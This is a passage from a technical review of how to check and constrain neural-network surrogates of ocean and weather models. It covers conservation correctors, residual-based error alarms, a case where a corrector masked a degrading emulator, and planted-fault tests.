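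The network in *Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of thunderstorms and other convection in ICON, a German atmospheric model, and a second set of outputs predicts the error in each answer. The researchers ranked these predicted errors against those on held-out data. In the version they studied most closely, ICON uses only the network's answer if the predicted error is among the lowest 10%, and only its conventional scheme's answer if the predicted error is above the 60th percentile. In between, it blends the two answers in proportion.

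In a one-year run, this mixture had an error in rainfall by latitude of 0.39 mm a day, compared with 0.49 for the conventional scheme alone and 0.60 for a network without mixing. But Heuer and colleagues chose the 10% and 60% limits because those limits gave the smallest error of all the settings they tried on that same year, so some of the gain may be luck. Over 20 years, the errors of the mixture and the conventional scheme were nearly equal, at 0.380 and 0.382.

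On data like the network's held-out set, limits of 10% and 60% would give it an average weight of 0.35. In ICON, a different model from the one that supplied its training data, the average weight was nearly twice as high, at 0.67, even though the conditions were less familiar. Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network is overconfident there. This is a serious weakness in a fallback trigger meant to detect unfamiliar conditions, because the network that makes the forecast also judges it.

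A physical residual does not have this weakness, since the network has no influence on the law. But input checks catch cases that a residual misses. The Florida surrogate does not take wind as an input. If a storm over the bay piles water against one shore, the network may predict an ordinary tide, which conserves water and passes the volume check. Checking only the surrogate's own inputs would not help much either if the sea level at the open boundary looks normal, so the check has to include the weather forecast as well.

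A wind check of this kind can run days before the storm arrives. A forecaster who sees winds stronger than any in the training year can reserve the processor cores and start ROMS from a complete state without waiting for the surrogate to fail.

The atmospheric examples avoid the restart problem because the conventional calculation runs in every column at every step, so the model can switch to it or blend it with the neural network's output at any moment. This makes the model slower, and Heuer and colleagues' coupled runs take about twice as long as the ordinary model. An ocean surrogate saves time only because the numerical model is not running, so blending the two in this way would eliminate the time saving.

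## Forcing predictions to obey a conservation law

Falling back on the numerical model is slow. A faster option is to make the surrogate's output conserve water, heat or salt. Developers can penalise violations during training, correct each prediction after the network makes it, or have the network predict flows and calculate the new state from them. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from atmospheric models.

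### Soft penalties

A soft penalty adds the violation to the training loss. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, write the loss as

L = α × (mean squared residual) + (1 − α) × (mean squared error)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. As with Chin's error bands, the developer has to divide a volume residual by its usual size first, or the penalty will be too small to matter.

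Beucler and colleagues tested the penalty on a network that calculates how clouds and convection heat and moisten a column of air in a climate model. Raising α reduced the violations but increased the ordinary errors. With no penalty, the network could violate the conservation laws more than a linear regression did.

In an ocean surrogate, a strong penalty would also conflict with the training data. The reference model's saved output has a nonzero residual floor, so a network that drives its own residual toward zero has to depart from that output.

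### Hard correctors

A hard corrector changes the network's output so that the law holds to within rounding error. One kind adds the same amount everywhere. If the ocean starts with heat content H₀ and the network predicts H₁, the corrected temperature is

θ′ = θ + (H₀ + A Q̄ Δt − H₁)/(ρ₀ c_p V)

where V is the volume of the ocean and the other symbols are those of the heat budget. A spurious gain of 1 W/m² over a five-day step requires a cooling of only 0.00003 °C.

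*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes a corrector of this kind in the atmospheric emulator ACE. Every six hours, it shifts the air temperature by the same amount everywhere so that the change in energy matches the energy supplied plus a set allowance for unaccounted heating. If the reference model's saved heat budget does not close, an ocean corrector needs a similar allowance, or it will alter even a perfect forecast.

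Another kind of corrector multiplies. If the predicted salinity field contains a mass of salt M and the budget requires M*, then

S′ = S × M*/M

Rescaling never makes a positive value negative, so it works well for salinity, ice and rain. It works poorly for temperature because the result depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. Rescaling in degrees Celsius changes the temperature of water at 30 °C thirty times as much as that of water at 1 °C, while rescaling in kelvin changes both almost equally.

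Global correctors make the total correct but can move the error somewhere else. If a surrogate creates heat only in the top 100 m of an ocean 3,700 m deep, cooling every depth equally takes 97% of that amount of heat from the water below. The total is then right, but the top is still too warm and the deep ocean is now too cold.

Projection makes the smallest change that satisfies the law. If the law is a set of linear equations Cy = b for the outputs y, the corrected output is

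y′ = y − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cy − b)

When the law only requires the values to add up to zero, the correction subtracts their average from each one. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in a test on heat conduction.

Singha relies on a useful property of projection, which is that it cannot move a prediction further from a correct answer that obeys the law. For linear laws the relation is exact:

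(raw error)² = (corrected error)² + (size of correction)²

Each term is a sum of squares over all the outputs, so the size of the correction is a lower limit on the raw error. But the correction usually improves accuracy only slightly. If temperatures are typically wrong by 0.2 °C and their average is wrong by 0.006 °C, removing the average error reduces the typical error by less than 0.1%.

Correcting the water budget of each cell also requires choosing which variable to change. The Florida surrogate's average residual was mostly between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. Removing it by changing the sea level would move the surface by 54 to 90 cm in half an hour, whereas the surrogate's typical sea-level error was 7 cm. In a cell 100 m wide and 5 m deep, changing the currents by a total of 1 cm/s or less would remove the same residual. Neighbouring cells share faces, so the corrector would have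 to adjust all the currents together.

A corrector can also calculate one output as the value that closes the budget. In the cloud study, Beucler and colleagues used the network to predict all but four outputs and calculated the remaining four from four conservation laws. Violations fell to about a billionth of a percent, and the mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. But the four calculated outputs had systematically larger errors, because errors in all the others carried over into them. Giving them more weight in the loss reduced this problem.

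The constrained network predicted the total heating and drying of each column more accurately, because that total appears in the energy law. It did not predict the separate parts of the total, or rainfall, more accurately. Beucler and colleagues also warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good results in a warmer climate.

### Networks that predict flows

In a flux-form design, the network predicts how much crosses each face between two cells, and a fixed formula updates the cells. *CLNO* (2026), which presents a network for compressible flow, uses the standard finite-volume update:

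M_new = M_old − Δt Σ (face area × predicted outward flux)

The sum is over the faces of the cell. *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* (2026) states that global conservation requires only that the two cells sharing a face use the same flux through it. The exchanges between cells then cancel in the global total, as in a numerical model, even if the network is untrained and its fluxes are nonsense.

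This design makes forecasts slower. According to *FluxNet* (2026), networks of this type usually predict the instantaneous flow between adjacent cells, so they have the same time-step limit as the numerical model. A current of 1 m/s crosses a 9 km cell in two and a half hours, so a one-day forecast would need at least ten steps. Training also works best with average flows through the cell faces, which most saved ocean output lacks.

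#### Sea ice

*FloeNet* describes a less strict version for sea ice. In each cell the network predicts growth, melt and transport, and the new ice mass is

m_new = m_old + Δt × (growth + melt + transport)

where melt is negative. The network also predicts the ice mass directly, but this sum overwrites that prediction every six hours. Snow and ice area follow the same procedure. If a mass comes out negative, the code adjusts the three terms until it is zero.

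The developers compared this design with a "full-state" network that has the same architecture but predicts the ice mass directly. They trained both networks on a simulation of 1969 to 2005 and also ran them in a pre-industrial climate and in one where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. The table gives the results for Arctic ice volume.

| Climate | Measure | Reference model | FloeNet | Full-state network |
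|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present day | Average error (km³) | – | +40 | +1,175 |
| Present day | Trend (km³ per year) | −167 | −166 | −132 |
| Pre-industrial | Average error (km³) | – | +2,645 | +3,470 |
| Rising carbon dioxide | Average error (km³) | – | +1,389 | +2,616 |
| Rising carbon dioxide | Trend (km³ per year) | −1,039 | −1,258 | −1,335 |

FloeNet did better on every line, but conservation may not be the reason. The two networks also predict different quantities, and learning growth and melt separately may help by itself. Two variants of FloeNet with the same conservation step did much worse. The standard version's typical error in Arctic ice thickness was 10 to 11 cm across three trainings. A five-day time step raised that error by 18.6 cm, and a convolutional architecture like Samudra's raised it by 9.5 cm.

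The design also does not guarantee that transport conserves ice over the whole ocean. Transport is one number per cell instead of a flow through each face, so ice that leaves one cell need not arrive in another. The paper describes no step that makes the transport terms cancel globally. When FloeNet repairs a negative mass, it can add ice to a cell and count it as transport without removing it from anywhere else. The budget closes to rounding error in every cell, but a user still has to sum the transport terms over the globe to check whether they create ice.

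#### The ocean

The hybrid model in *HybridOM* uses flux form for its physical core. Temperature and salinity, both written C here, change according to

∂C/∂t = −∇·(uC − K∇C)

where u is the current and K is the strength of mixing. This step only moves heat and salt around. A neural network then adds a correction to the new state, and nothing makes that correction sum to zero, so the model as a whole can gain or lose any amount of heat.

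The model is forced by wind and air temperature, with no surface heat flux, and its lowest level is at about 644 m, so the neural correction presumably has to supply the heat that crosses the surface and the model's lower boundary. The developers' description of the model as "strictly maintaining physical consistency" is therefore too strong for the heat budget.

HybridOM still forecasts well. In simulations of 2020 on a half-degree grid, its mean squared temperature error after 40 days was 0.496, compared with 0.528 for the next-best network. It ran 211 and 271 times faster than two versions of the conventional Princeton Ocean Model on graphics processors.

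Removing the flux-form core for temperature and salinity raised the combined error in those two variables by less than 1% after 10 days and by 5% after 50 days. It also raised the 50-day error in upper-ocean heat content by 9%. Removing the core that handles the currents raised that heat-content error by 12%, so conservative heat transport was not the only part of the model that reduced it. These errors are measured against a reanalysis, so a user who wants to check the heat budget has to sum the neural correction over the ocean and compare the total with an independent estimate of surface heating.

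### What correctors have improved

The best case for correctors comes from weather forecasting. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained two versions of FuXi, a neural weather model, on ERA5, a gridded record of past weather. One version had correctors that rescale humidity, rainfall and air temperature by global factors so that the budgets of dry air, water and energy balance. The correctors were active in both training and forecasting.

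The correctors cut the water residual from about a billion kilograms to at most a thousand kilograms, and the energy residual from about 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 W/m² over the Earth's surface, to about 10⁹ watts. Rainfall forecasts improved the most. Without correctors, they were about 20% worse than ECMWF's leading numerical forecast for the first two days. With correctors, they were only slightly worse up to day three and 5 to 7% better after that. Other variables improved mainly after day four, and the forecasts were as blurred as before.

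Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement in rainfall predictions to reduced drizzle. The uncorrected network predicted light rain over deserts and other dry places. Such drizzle makes the global total too high, so the corrector scales down the rain everywhere, including where it was right. This raises the training loss, and the network learns not to predict drizzle in dry places.

Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report similar benefits for long runs of ACE2, an atmospheric emulator that shifts surface pressure to conserve dry air and rescales rainfall to balance the water budget. ACE2 ran for 1,000 years without a drift in total moisture, whereas surface pressure had drifted in its predecessor. It also has a larger network and a different loss, so the correctors may not explain all of the improvement. The rainfall corrector cannot have stabilised the run directly, because ACE2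 does not use its rainfall as input to the next step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the correctors' effect by training ACE2 further with them on or off. Without correction, the global dry-air pressure drifted by up to 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of the weight of the atmosphere. With it, the drift was 0.06 pascals. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. After one day, corrected forecasts had 1% less error in temperature and 2.6% less in rainfall. After three days the rainfall advantage was gone, and over ten days the corrected forecasts had 2.5% more error. The test months fell within ACE2's original training period, which may have made every version look more accurate than it is.

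### A corrector that hid a failing network

Once a corrector is in place, the output closes its budget whatever the network predicts, so a budget check on the corrected output will always pass. The quantity to monitor is the size of the correction. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), who had all worked on the FuXi correctors, show in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* how badly the network can deteriorate while the budget still closes.

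CAMulator emulates CAM6, a conventional climate model, by predicting the state of the global atmosphere every six hours. During fine-tuning, which trains part of an already trained network further, a corrector rescaled CAMulator's rainfall, and the loss compared the corrected rainfall with CAM6's.

The corrector uses the water budget of the whole atmosphere. If E is the total evaporation, T the increase in stored moisture and P the total predicted rain, the budget requires P = E − T. The corrector multiplies the rain in every cell by

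r = (E − T)/P

A perfectly balanced forecast has r = 1, and r − 1 is the size of the correction.

Over 18 epochs, or passes through the training data, the model improved by the usual measures while the correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. Every delivered field closed its water budget to machine precision. The raw rainfall fell from 4.0% to 19.8% below CAM6's total, while the corrected rainfall rose from 1.7% to 0.5% below it. Raising the raw rainfall from 80.2% of CAM6's total to 99.5% takes a factor of 1.241, which matches the final correction of 24.1%.

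Chapman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the drift. A second run drifted further, with some corrections above 60%. The mass and energy corrections stayed near 0.01%, so the network as a whole had not become unstable. Repeating the sums at higher precision changed the correction by only tenths of a percent.

They also applied the corrector to CAM6's own output for 1980. The average correction was 0.024%, with a standard deviation of 2.22% from one six-hour step to the next. CAM6 itself conserves water, so this spread comes from calculating the budget with six-hourly data, which also causes the residual floor. The corrector would therefore typically change the total rainfall of a perfect forecast by about 2%.

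#### Why the loss could not see the drift

The cause is a few lines of algebra. Write p for the raw rainfall in each cell, Σp for its global total and Q for the total that the budget requires. The corrected field is

C(p) = Q p/Σp

If the network multiplies all its rainfall by a constant a, the corrected field becomes

C(ap) = Q ap/(aΣp) = Q p/Σp = C(p)

Multiplying the raw rain field by a constant a does not change the corrected field, because the rescaling cancels a. If the budget requires 100 units of rain, a network that predicts 80 gets a factor of 1.25 and one that predicts 50 gets a factor of 2. If both predict the same pattern of rain, their corrected fields are identical and so are their losses. The slope of the loss with respect to a is therefore zero, so training on this loss does not restore the raw amount when something else changes it.

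This also explains how the same corrector could help FuXi. The loss still penalizes errors in the pattern of rainfall, such as drizzle over a desert, but not errors in the overall amount.

The algebra does not explain why predicted rainfall decreased instead of increasing, and Chapman and colleagues did not isolate the reason. They suggest that other variables affect the rainfall prediction because they share the network's weights. They also note that training on squared error favours predicting too little rain when the network cannot place storms exactly. Temperature and humidity may have avoided this problem because the loss constrains them at many levels, whereas nothing else constrained total rainfall.

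An ocean heat corrector has the same problem. If the network adds a constant c to every temperature, the corrector's uniform shift subtracts it, so the corrected temperatures and the loss don't change. Whether a real surrogate would drift this way depends on the rest of its training.

#### The remedy and the ablation

Chapman and colleagues resumed training from the damaged network with two changes. They computed the loss on the raw prediction and added a soft penalty of 0.1 × (r − 1)² to discourage imbalance. They still applied the corrector to the delivered forecast. The correction fell from 24% to below 1% within one epoch and stayed near zero for 64 more. In the last five epochs it averaged 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.9%.

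That spread is less than half of CAM6's 2.22%, so the network's budget now balances more closely than that of its training data. The raw rainfall total also moved back toward CAM6's value. This is better evidence than the spread that the network improved, because the penalty acts directly on the correction.

To find out which change mattered, they started four short training runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the network. The table gives the average correction in each run.

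| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss uses corrected rainfall | 60–70% within one epoch, then partly receding | 0.5% |
| Loss uses raw rainfall | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Only the original combination failed, with its raw rainfall falling to about 40% below CAM6's. Either change alone prevented this. The other three runs varied by 1.6 to 3.1% from step to step, so the differences among them are not meaningful. Chapman and colleagues prefer a loss on the raw output because a penalty works only if its weight is well chosen.

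The study covers only one emulator and one corrector, with four single runs of four epochs each. Chapman and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the raw fields, show that the corrected forecasts got worse, or test a corrector that is switched on only after training. The corrections come from training steps, so the effect of large repeated corrections in a long rollout is unknown. ACE2 uses the same rainfall corrector and also calculates its loss after correction, but its published results do not include the size of the correction, so they don't show whether its raw rainfall drifted.

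Zhang and colleagues trained ACE2 networks with and without the corrector, then compared them with it switched off. Those trained with it made 60% larger rainfall errors after one day and 7% larger errors after three days. After 10 and 30 days their rainfall errors were 13% and 16% smaller, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though at 10 days their temperature forecasts were still 12% worse. These results come from three training runs per version. In a test of nine runs, adding a small loss on the raw rainfall turned a 4.9% disadvantage after three days into a 4.4% advantage. It also made the corrected one-day forecasts slightly better.

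### What to log

A developer who uses a corrector should record the raw residual at every step, before the corrector acts. The thresholds from the earlier sections still apply to this residual, but a small value does not prove that the forecast is accurate. The budget sums need at least 32-bit numbers. In CAMulator, summing the budget in 16-bit format distorted the correction by 0.22% on average and up to 0.52%.

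A log of the correction should include its signed average as well as its spread. In CAMulator, a correction of 2.4% in a single step would have been ordinary, because CAM6's own data vary by 2.22%. But an average of 2.4% over 100 independent steps would lie more than ten standard errors from CAM6's average of 0.024%. Logging the average could therefore have revealed the problem in the first epoch, long before the correction reached 24%.

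The raw and corrected fields should each be scored for skill against the reference model. If the corrected score holds steady while the raw score worsens, the corrector is hiding a fault in the network. An occasional rollout with the corrector off shows how much the network depends on it. All of these records should be kept during real forecasts too, because a network that needed small corrections in training may need large ones in an unfamiliar storm or a warmer climate.

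A flux-form network applies no correction that the developer could log. The developer can instead compare the network's predicted flows with the reference model's, as the FloeNet study does for growth, melt and transport.

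## Whether physical checks catch real errors

A residual alarm is useful only if forecasts with larger residuals also tend to have larger field errors. The Florida and northwestern Pacific studies do not show whether this is true, because neither compares the scores of individual forecasts with their errors. The most direct evidence comes from simulated airflow around wings, and weather forecasting provides further evidence.

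### What theory predicts

Suppose the correct answer is y and the forecast is y + e, where e is the field error. If e is small, the forecast's residual is

R(y + e) ≈ r₀ + Le

Here r₀ is the residual of the correct answer, or residual floor, and L is a linear operator that maps an error to the resulting change in the residual. This linear approximation is almost exact for the volume budget, where the only nonlinear part is the effect of sea level on the depth of the flow. For the equations of motion, in which the velocity multiplies its own gradient, it holds only for small errors.

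If Le = 0, the residual stays the same however large the error is. Such errors form the null space of L, which is very large for an ocean surrogate. The Florida surrogate predicts 37 numbers in each column at each step, consisting of the sea level and three velocity components in each of 12 layers. The volume check has one equation per column, so at least 36 of every 37 independent error patterns leave the residual unchanged.

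Some of the error patterns that a volume check misses are unlikely in practice, but others are plausible. In an estuary, fresh water flows out near the surface while salty water flows in below it. If the two layers are equally thick and a surrogate makes both flows 10 cm/s too fast, the errors cancel in the net transport, so the volume check cannot detect them.

For the part of the error outside the null space, e₁, a small residual does give a limit:

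‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖R‖ + ‖r₀‖)/σ

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all cells. σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of L, which measures the residual's weakest response to an error outside the null space. Mathematicians call 1/σ a stability constant. If σ is tiny, the error can be large even when the residual is small.

The volume check is much more sensitive to current errors that vary over short distances. In water 5 m deep, an error of up to 0.1 m/s that varies along the flow with a wavelength of 1 km produces a residual of up to 3 × 10⁻³ m/s. With a wavelength of 40 km, the same error produces a residual of only up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, which is below the 2 × 10⁻⁴ m/s that interpolation to cell centres can cause in a correct forecast.

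A larger residual reliably indicates a larger error only when the errors being compared have similar patterns. A single network's errors may well have similar patterns from forecast to forecast, because they come from the same design and training data, but this has to be measured.

### A direct test on airflow

Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, made this measurement for steady airflow around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They used a public set of about 1,000 simulations and kept 200 for testing. Their networks predict two velocity components, the pressure and the turbulent viscosity, which represents the effect of unresolved eddies. They calculated each prediction's residual, which is how far it departs from conservation of mass and from two momentum equations, and compared the average residual with the true error in the predicted fields.

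The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the cases by residual and by error gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For Transolver, a strong published network design, it averaged 0.61 over five trainings and ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. The table compares this with the other results.

| Network and test | Rank correlation between residual and error |
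|---|---|
| Transolver | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | 0.85 |
| Weaker grid network, trained with a penalty on the residual | 0.40 |
| Same grid network, trained without the penalty | 0.61 |
| Grid network with penalty, unfamiliar wind angles | 0.31 |
| Grid network with penalty, unfamiliar Reynolds numbers | 0.75 |
| Grid network on a second dataset, smooth flow round blunt bodies | 0.77 |

The correlation is positive everywhere, but its size is hard to predict. MeshGraphNet's correlation is high partly because its errors vary widely, which makes the cases easier to rank. The correlation weakened for unfamiliar wind angles but not for unfamiliar Reynolds numbers, which rise with flow speed.

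The soft penalty appears to have made the volume check worse at detecting errors. A likely reason is that training against the residual removes the errors that affect the residual and leaves the others. Anyone who trains an ocean surrogate with a volume penalty should remeasure how well the volume check works, or use a check on a different law.

A high correlation also does not mean the forecasts are good. Adding a learned correction step to the grid network raised its correlation from 0.40 to 0.83 but increased its mean squared pressure error by 57%.

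#### How many bad cases the residual found

Jabbary and Ghanavati tested whether the residual could flag large errors. They treated the 20 test cases with the largest errors as bad and the other 180 as good. The bad case had the larger residual in 87% of the 3,600 possible pairs of one bad and one good case, which is an AUROC of 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5.

They also trained five networks and measured how much the predictions differed (the ensemble spread). The spread's AUROC was 0.89, and combining its ranks with those of the residual gave 0.91. With only 20 bad cases, each figure is uncertain by about 0.05, so the test cannot establish which score is best.

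An alarm with an AUROC of 0.87, set to flag 5% of the good cases, would catch only about half of the bad ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Catching 90% of the bad cases at the same false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.98.

Another test rejects the least trusted tenth of cases and measures how much this lowers the average error. Rejecting the tenth with the largest true errors gives the greatest possible improvement. Choosing cases by the residual alone achieved 67% of that improvement, and choosing them by the residual combined with the ensemble spread achieved 91%.

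With the combined score, the average error fell only from 0.40% to 0.35%, because the networks were already accurate. Even the worst tenth of an accurate surrogate's forecasts may be usable, so an ocean test should define bad forecasts by a fixed error tolerance rather than as the worst tenth.

The complete residual check took about 1 millisecond per case, while running the five networks needed for the ensemble spread took about 10 seconds. Two networks gave almost the same combined AUROC as five, which would help developers of ocean surrogates who can't train many.

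#### Finding the error within a field

The residual was a poor indicator of where the errors were. Within a single prediction, the rank correlation between residual and error across cells was about 0.2. Averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 cells raised this to about 0.3, and the averaged residual distinguished the blocks with the largest errors from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.7.

One reason may be that a surrogate can break a law in one place and cause an error in another. If it creates water at the mouth of a bay and spreads it evenly, the residual is large at the mouth, but the sea level is wrong everywhere. The airflow check also skips the cells next to the wing, where errors are often largest. An ocean check that skips coastal cells would have a similar gap.

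Jabbary and Ghanavati also tested the airfoil-trained network on a cylinder, a shape absent from the training data. The predicted flow was visibly wrong. Far from the body, the residual was about seven times as large as for well-predicted airfoils, after adjusting for wind speed. A ring of high residuals surrounded the cylinder, but the same ring surrounded the well-predicted airfoils, so it was not evidence of a fault. A map of residuals along a coastline likewise needs to be compared with maps from normal cases.

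### Why a lower residual can mean a larger error

In another experiment, Jabbary and Ghanavati applied a learned correction repeatedly to the predictions of one grid network. The residual rose at every stage shown here, even though the predictions became more accurate than at the start.

| Rounds of correction | Average residual | Mean squared error of one velocity component | Rank correlation across cases |
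|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.92 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.46 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 2.58 | 0.71 |

After three rounds of correction, the error was 42% lower and the residual nearly five times higher. Further rounds raised both. Meanwhile, the residual became better at ranking different cases. It can therefore identify the worse of two forecasts from the same surrogate and still be misleading about whether a correction has improved one of them. These results come from a single trained network, so the direction of the changes matters more than their exact size.

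The study's residual-floor theorem explains how this can happen, assuming that the correct answer has a nonzero residual on the grid where the check runs. In the airflow data, one cause of that residual is that the grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing. A uniform wind that blows straight through the wing has no gradients, so every term in the equations is zero, and so is the residual. Similarly, a motionless sea conserves water whatever the tide is doing.

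The uniform wind had a residual of zero in all 200 test cases, while the simulations used as the correct answer averaged 0.19. One network's overly smooth predictions had a lower residual than the correct answer in 160 of the 200 cases. Even with the added condition that air must not move at the wing's surface, the uniform wind had a residual of 0.07, still below the simulations' 0.19.

The theorem also gives the size of the displacement. Near the correct answer, the smallest error that minimises the residual is

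e = −L⁺r₀, with ‖e‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖/σ

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L. A method that only minimises the residual would move a perfect forecast away from the truth by this amount.

Suppose the residual floor is 2 × 10⁻⁴ m/s in water 5 m deep, and a corrector may change only the currents. Changes of a few millimetres per second remove the floor if it varies from one 100 m cell to the next, but if it varies with a wavelength of 40 km, removing it takes false currents of about 0.25 m/s.

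The same formula explains why the alarm can still work. When a forecast is badly wrong, Le is much larger than r₀ and the residual grows with the error, but when the error is small, the residual is mostly r₀. The ranking should therefore get worse as a surrogate improves, but the evidence is mixed. MeshGraphNet, whose errors were large and varied, had the strongest correlation, as expected, but Transolver had a stronger correlation than the much less accurate grid network trained with the penalty.

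Using the residual to reject corrections worked better than minimising it. Jabbary and Ghanavati accepted a learned correction only if it did not raise the residual. If it did, they halved the correction, up to four times. In 600 tests on Transolver, their method accepted some correction in 99.8% of cases, and the accepted correction reduced the true error in 89% of them, by a median of 5.8%. A network trained on correct answers produced the corrections, and giving it the residual as an extra input did not make it more accurate.

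These figures are unlikely to carry over directly to the ocean. The airflow check has three equations for four predicted quantities at each point, while the Florida volume check has one equation for 37. But the volume budget can have a much lower floor if the developer saves the transports through the cell faces. The correlation of 0.77 in the second airflow dataset, whose equations contain no approximate turbulence term, suggests that a lower floor would help. An ocean volume check may therefore rank the errors it can detect quite well but miss more kinds of error.

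### Faults that physical checks exposed in weather models

For full-scale forecasting systems, the best evidence comes from atmospheric models. In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) examined Pangu-Weather, an early neural-network weather model, and inferred its vertical motion from its horizontal winds by assuming conservation of mass. In forecasts from September 2023, this motion was about 40% weaker over the sea than in a physics-based model at the same nominal resolution.

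The part of the wind that converges and spreads out also weakened relative to the rotating part as lead time increased. Yet Pangu-Weather's average errors were slightly smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model between days three and ten. In 2024, Bonavita's *On the potential and limitations of ML forecast models* reported the same weakening in GraphCast and FourCastNet. A journal article, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, followed later that year.

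By comparing each quantity with its normal size in ERA5 and in physics-based forecasts, Bonavita found too little wind convergence in machine-learned weather forecasts. A check that flags only large residuals would have missed this fault, because a wind field with too little convergence is closer to geostrophic balance. In an ocean surrogate, the same fault would weaken upwelling, which brings cold, nutrient-rich water to the surface.

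Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, later measured mass, water and energy as well. They analysed ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020 for three neural weather models, as well as for NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver with neural networks, and ECMWF's physics-based IFS. The table gives budget results over the full ten days and balance results at day ten. Except for dry air, every figure is a difference from ERA5, and the ideal value is zero.

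| Measure | IFS | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
| Drift in water vapour (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |
| Drift in total energy (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 | – |
| Geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.79 |
| Hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

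Over ten days, Pangu-Weather dried the atmosphere by about 2.7% compared with ERA5, while GraphCast moistened it by about 1.8%. Pangu-Weather lost energy at a rate equivalent to roughly 5 watts per square metre, and the physics-based IFS lost about 3. The IFS lost more than GraphCast did, so an energy check would not have separated it from the networks. The calculation of NeuralGCM's dry-air figure uses ERA5's surface pressure, so it is not an independent test.

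A model can do well on one physical check and badly on others. At day ten, FuXi had the lowest hydrostatic imbalance but by far the largest geostrophic imbalance, and it had too much energy at small scales. GraphCast also had low hydrostatic imbalance, but its forecasts were heavily smoothed. By day ten, its winds kept less than half of the normal energy at scales below about 1,100 km.

The two studies reached opposite results about Pangu-Weather's winds. Bonavita found that the part out of geostrophic balance was too weak, but Kasteleyn and colleagues found a larger imbalance than in ERA5. Their methods may explain the difference. Bonavita averaged the strength of the unbalanced wind over three days and left out latitudes within 20° of the equator, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues used a root-mean-square difference over a year and left out only those within 10°. A root-mean-square score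 gives a lot of weight to the false winds that the geostrophic formula produces near the equator.

The sign of a residual can reveal a fault that its size does not. Sha and colleagues found that the uncorrected FuXi had conservation errors like those in ERA5, but only ERA5's mostly averaged out to zero. They traced FuXi's dry-air conservation errors to negative humidity values in its output, which a simple range check would also have caught.

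Physics-based models can fail such checks too. ECMWF's *Fixing water and energy budget imbalances* shows that, in the IFS, the daily change in the atmosphere's total water did not match evaporation minus rainfall. ECMWF then switched on corrections to the total mass of water vapour and the other forms of water. For an ocean surrogate, the closest equivalent is Samudra's weak response to added heat, which showed up in its heat budget.

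Physical diagnostics can also separate forecasts that ordinary scores rate as similar. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 820 extreme weather events with ERA5, using 25 quantities such as moisture transport and the winds around a cyclone's centre. For one tropical cyclone, two forecasts differed by at most 10% in each of 15 field errors but by 9.5 points out of 100 in the physical score. Because the score measures the difference from ERA5, a forecast cannot improve its score by being too smooth. However, the score cannot flag errors in a new forecast, because the ERA5 data for that period do not exist yet.

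### Planting known faults

A developer can find out which errors a physical check detects by adding errors of known size to correct data. The best data to start with is held-out output from the reference model, processed like the training data. The developer copies this output, adds one error to the copy and runs every check on both versions. Any difference in a check's score then comes from the added error.

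The table gives the expected results for two surrogates. The coastal one has 100 m cells, 5 m deep water and half-hourly output, and the global one predicts daily means.

| Planted fault | Surrogate | Check that should respond | Checks that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete state from another day | Either | None, after the first step | All |
| An eddy moved 50 km north, with its sea level, currents, temperature and salinity | Global | Almost none: geostrophic imbalance of about 1% of the eddy's currents at 30°N | Density layering, global heat budget |
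| The same eddy with only its sea level moved | Global | Geostrophic balance, by about the strength of the eddy's currents | Density layering, global heat budget |
| All fields smoothed horizontally | Either | Kinetic energy, which falls | Alarms that sound only for large residuals |
| Sea level 10 cm too high everywhere from one step onward | Coastal | Volume total for the whole region, at that step | Geostrophic balance; volume residual of a single cell |
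| Random noise of 1 cm/s in the currents, different in every cell | Coastal | Volume residual of single cells, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s | Volume total for the whole region |
| A smooth current error of 1 cm/s with a wavelength of 40 km | Coastal | None: the volume residual is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ m/s | All |
| Water 0.05 °C too warm everywhere | Global | Heat budget | Density layering, geostrophic balance |

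The state from another day is the most useful control. It obeys every law as well as the reference model does, but its eddies, tides and storms are wrong. If the developer draws the days at random, each check should have an AUROC of about 0.5 from the second step onward. A much higher value would mean that the test is faulty, for example because the planted states contain more storms than the clean ones.

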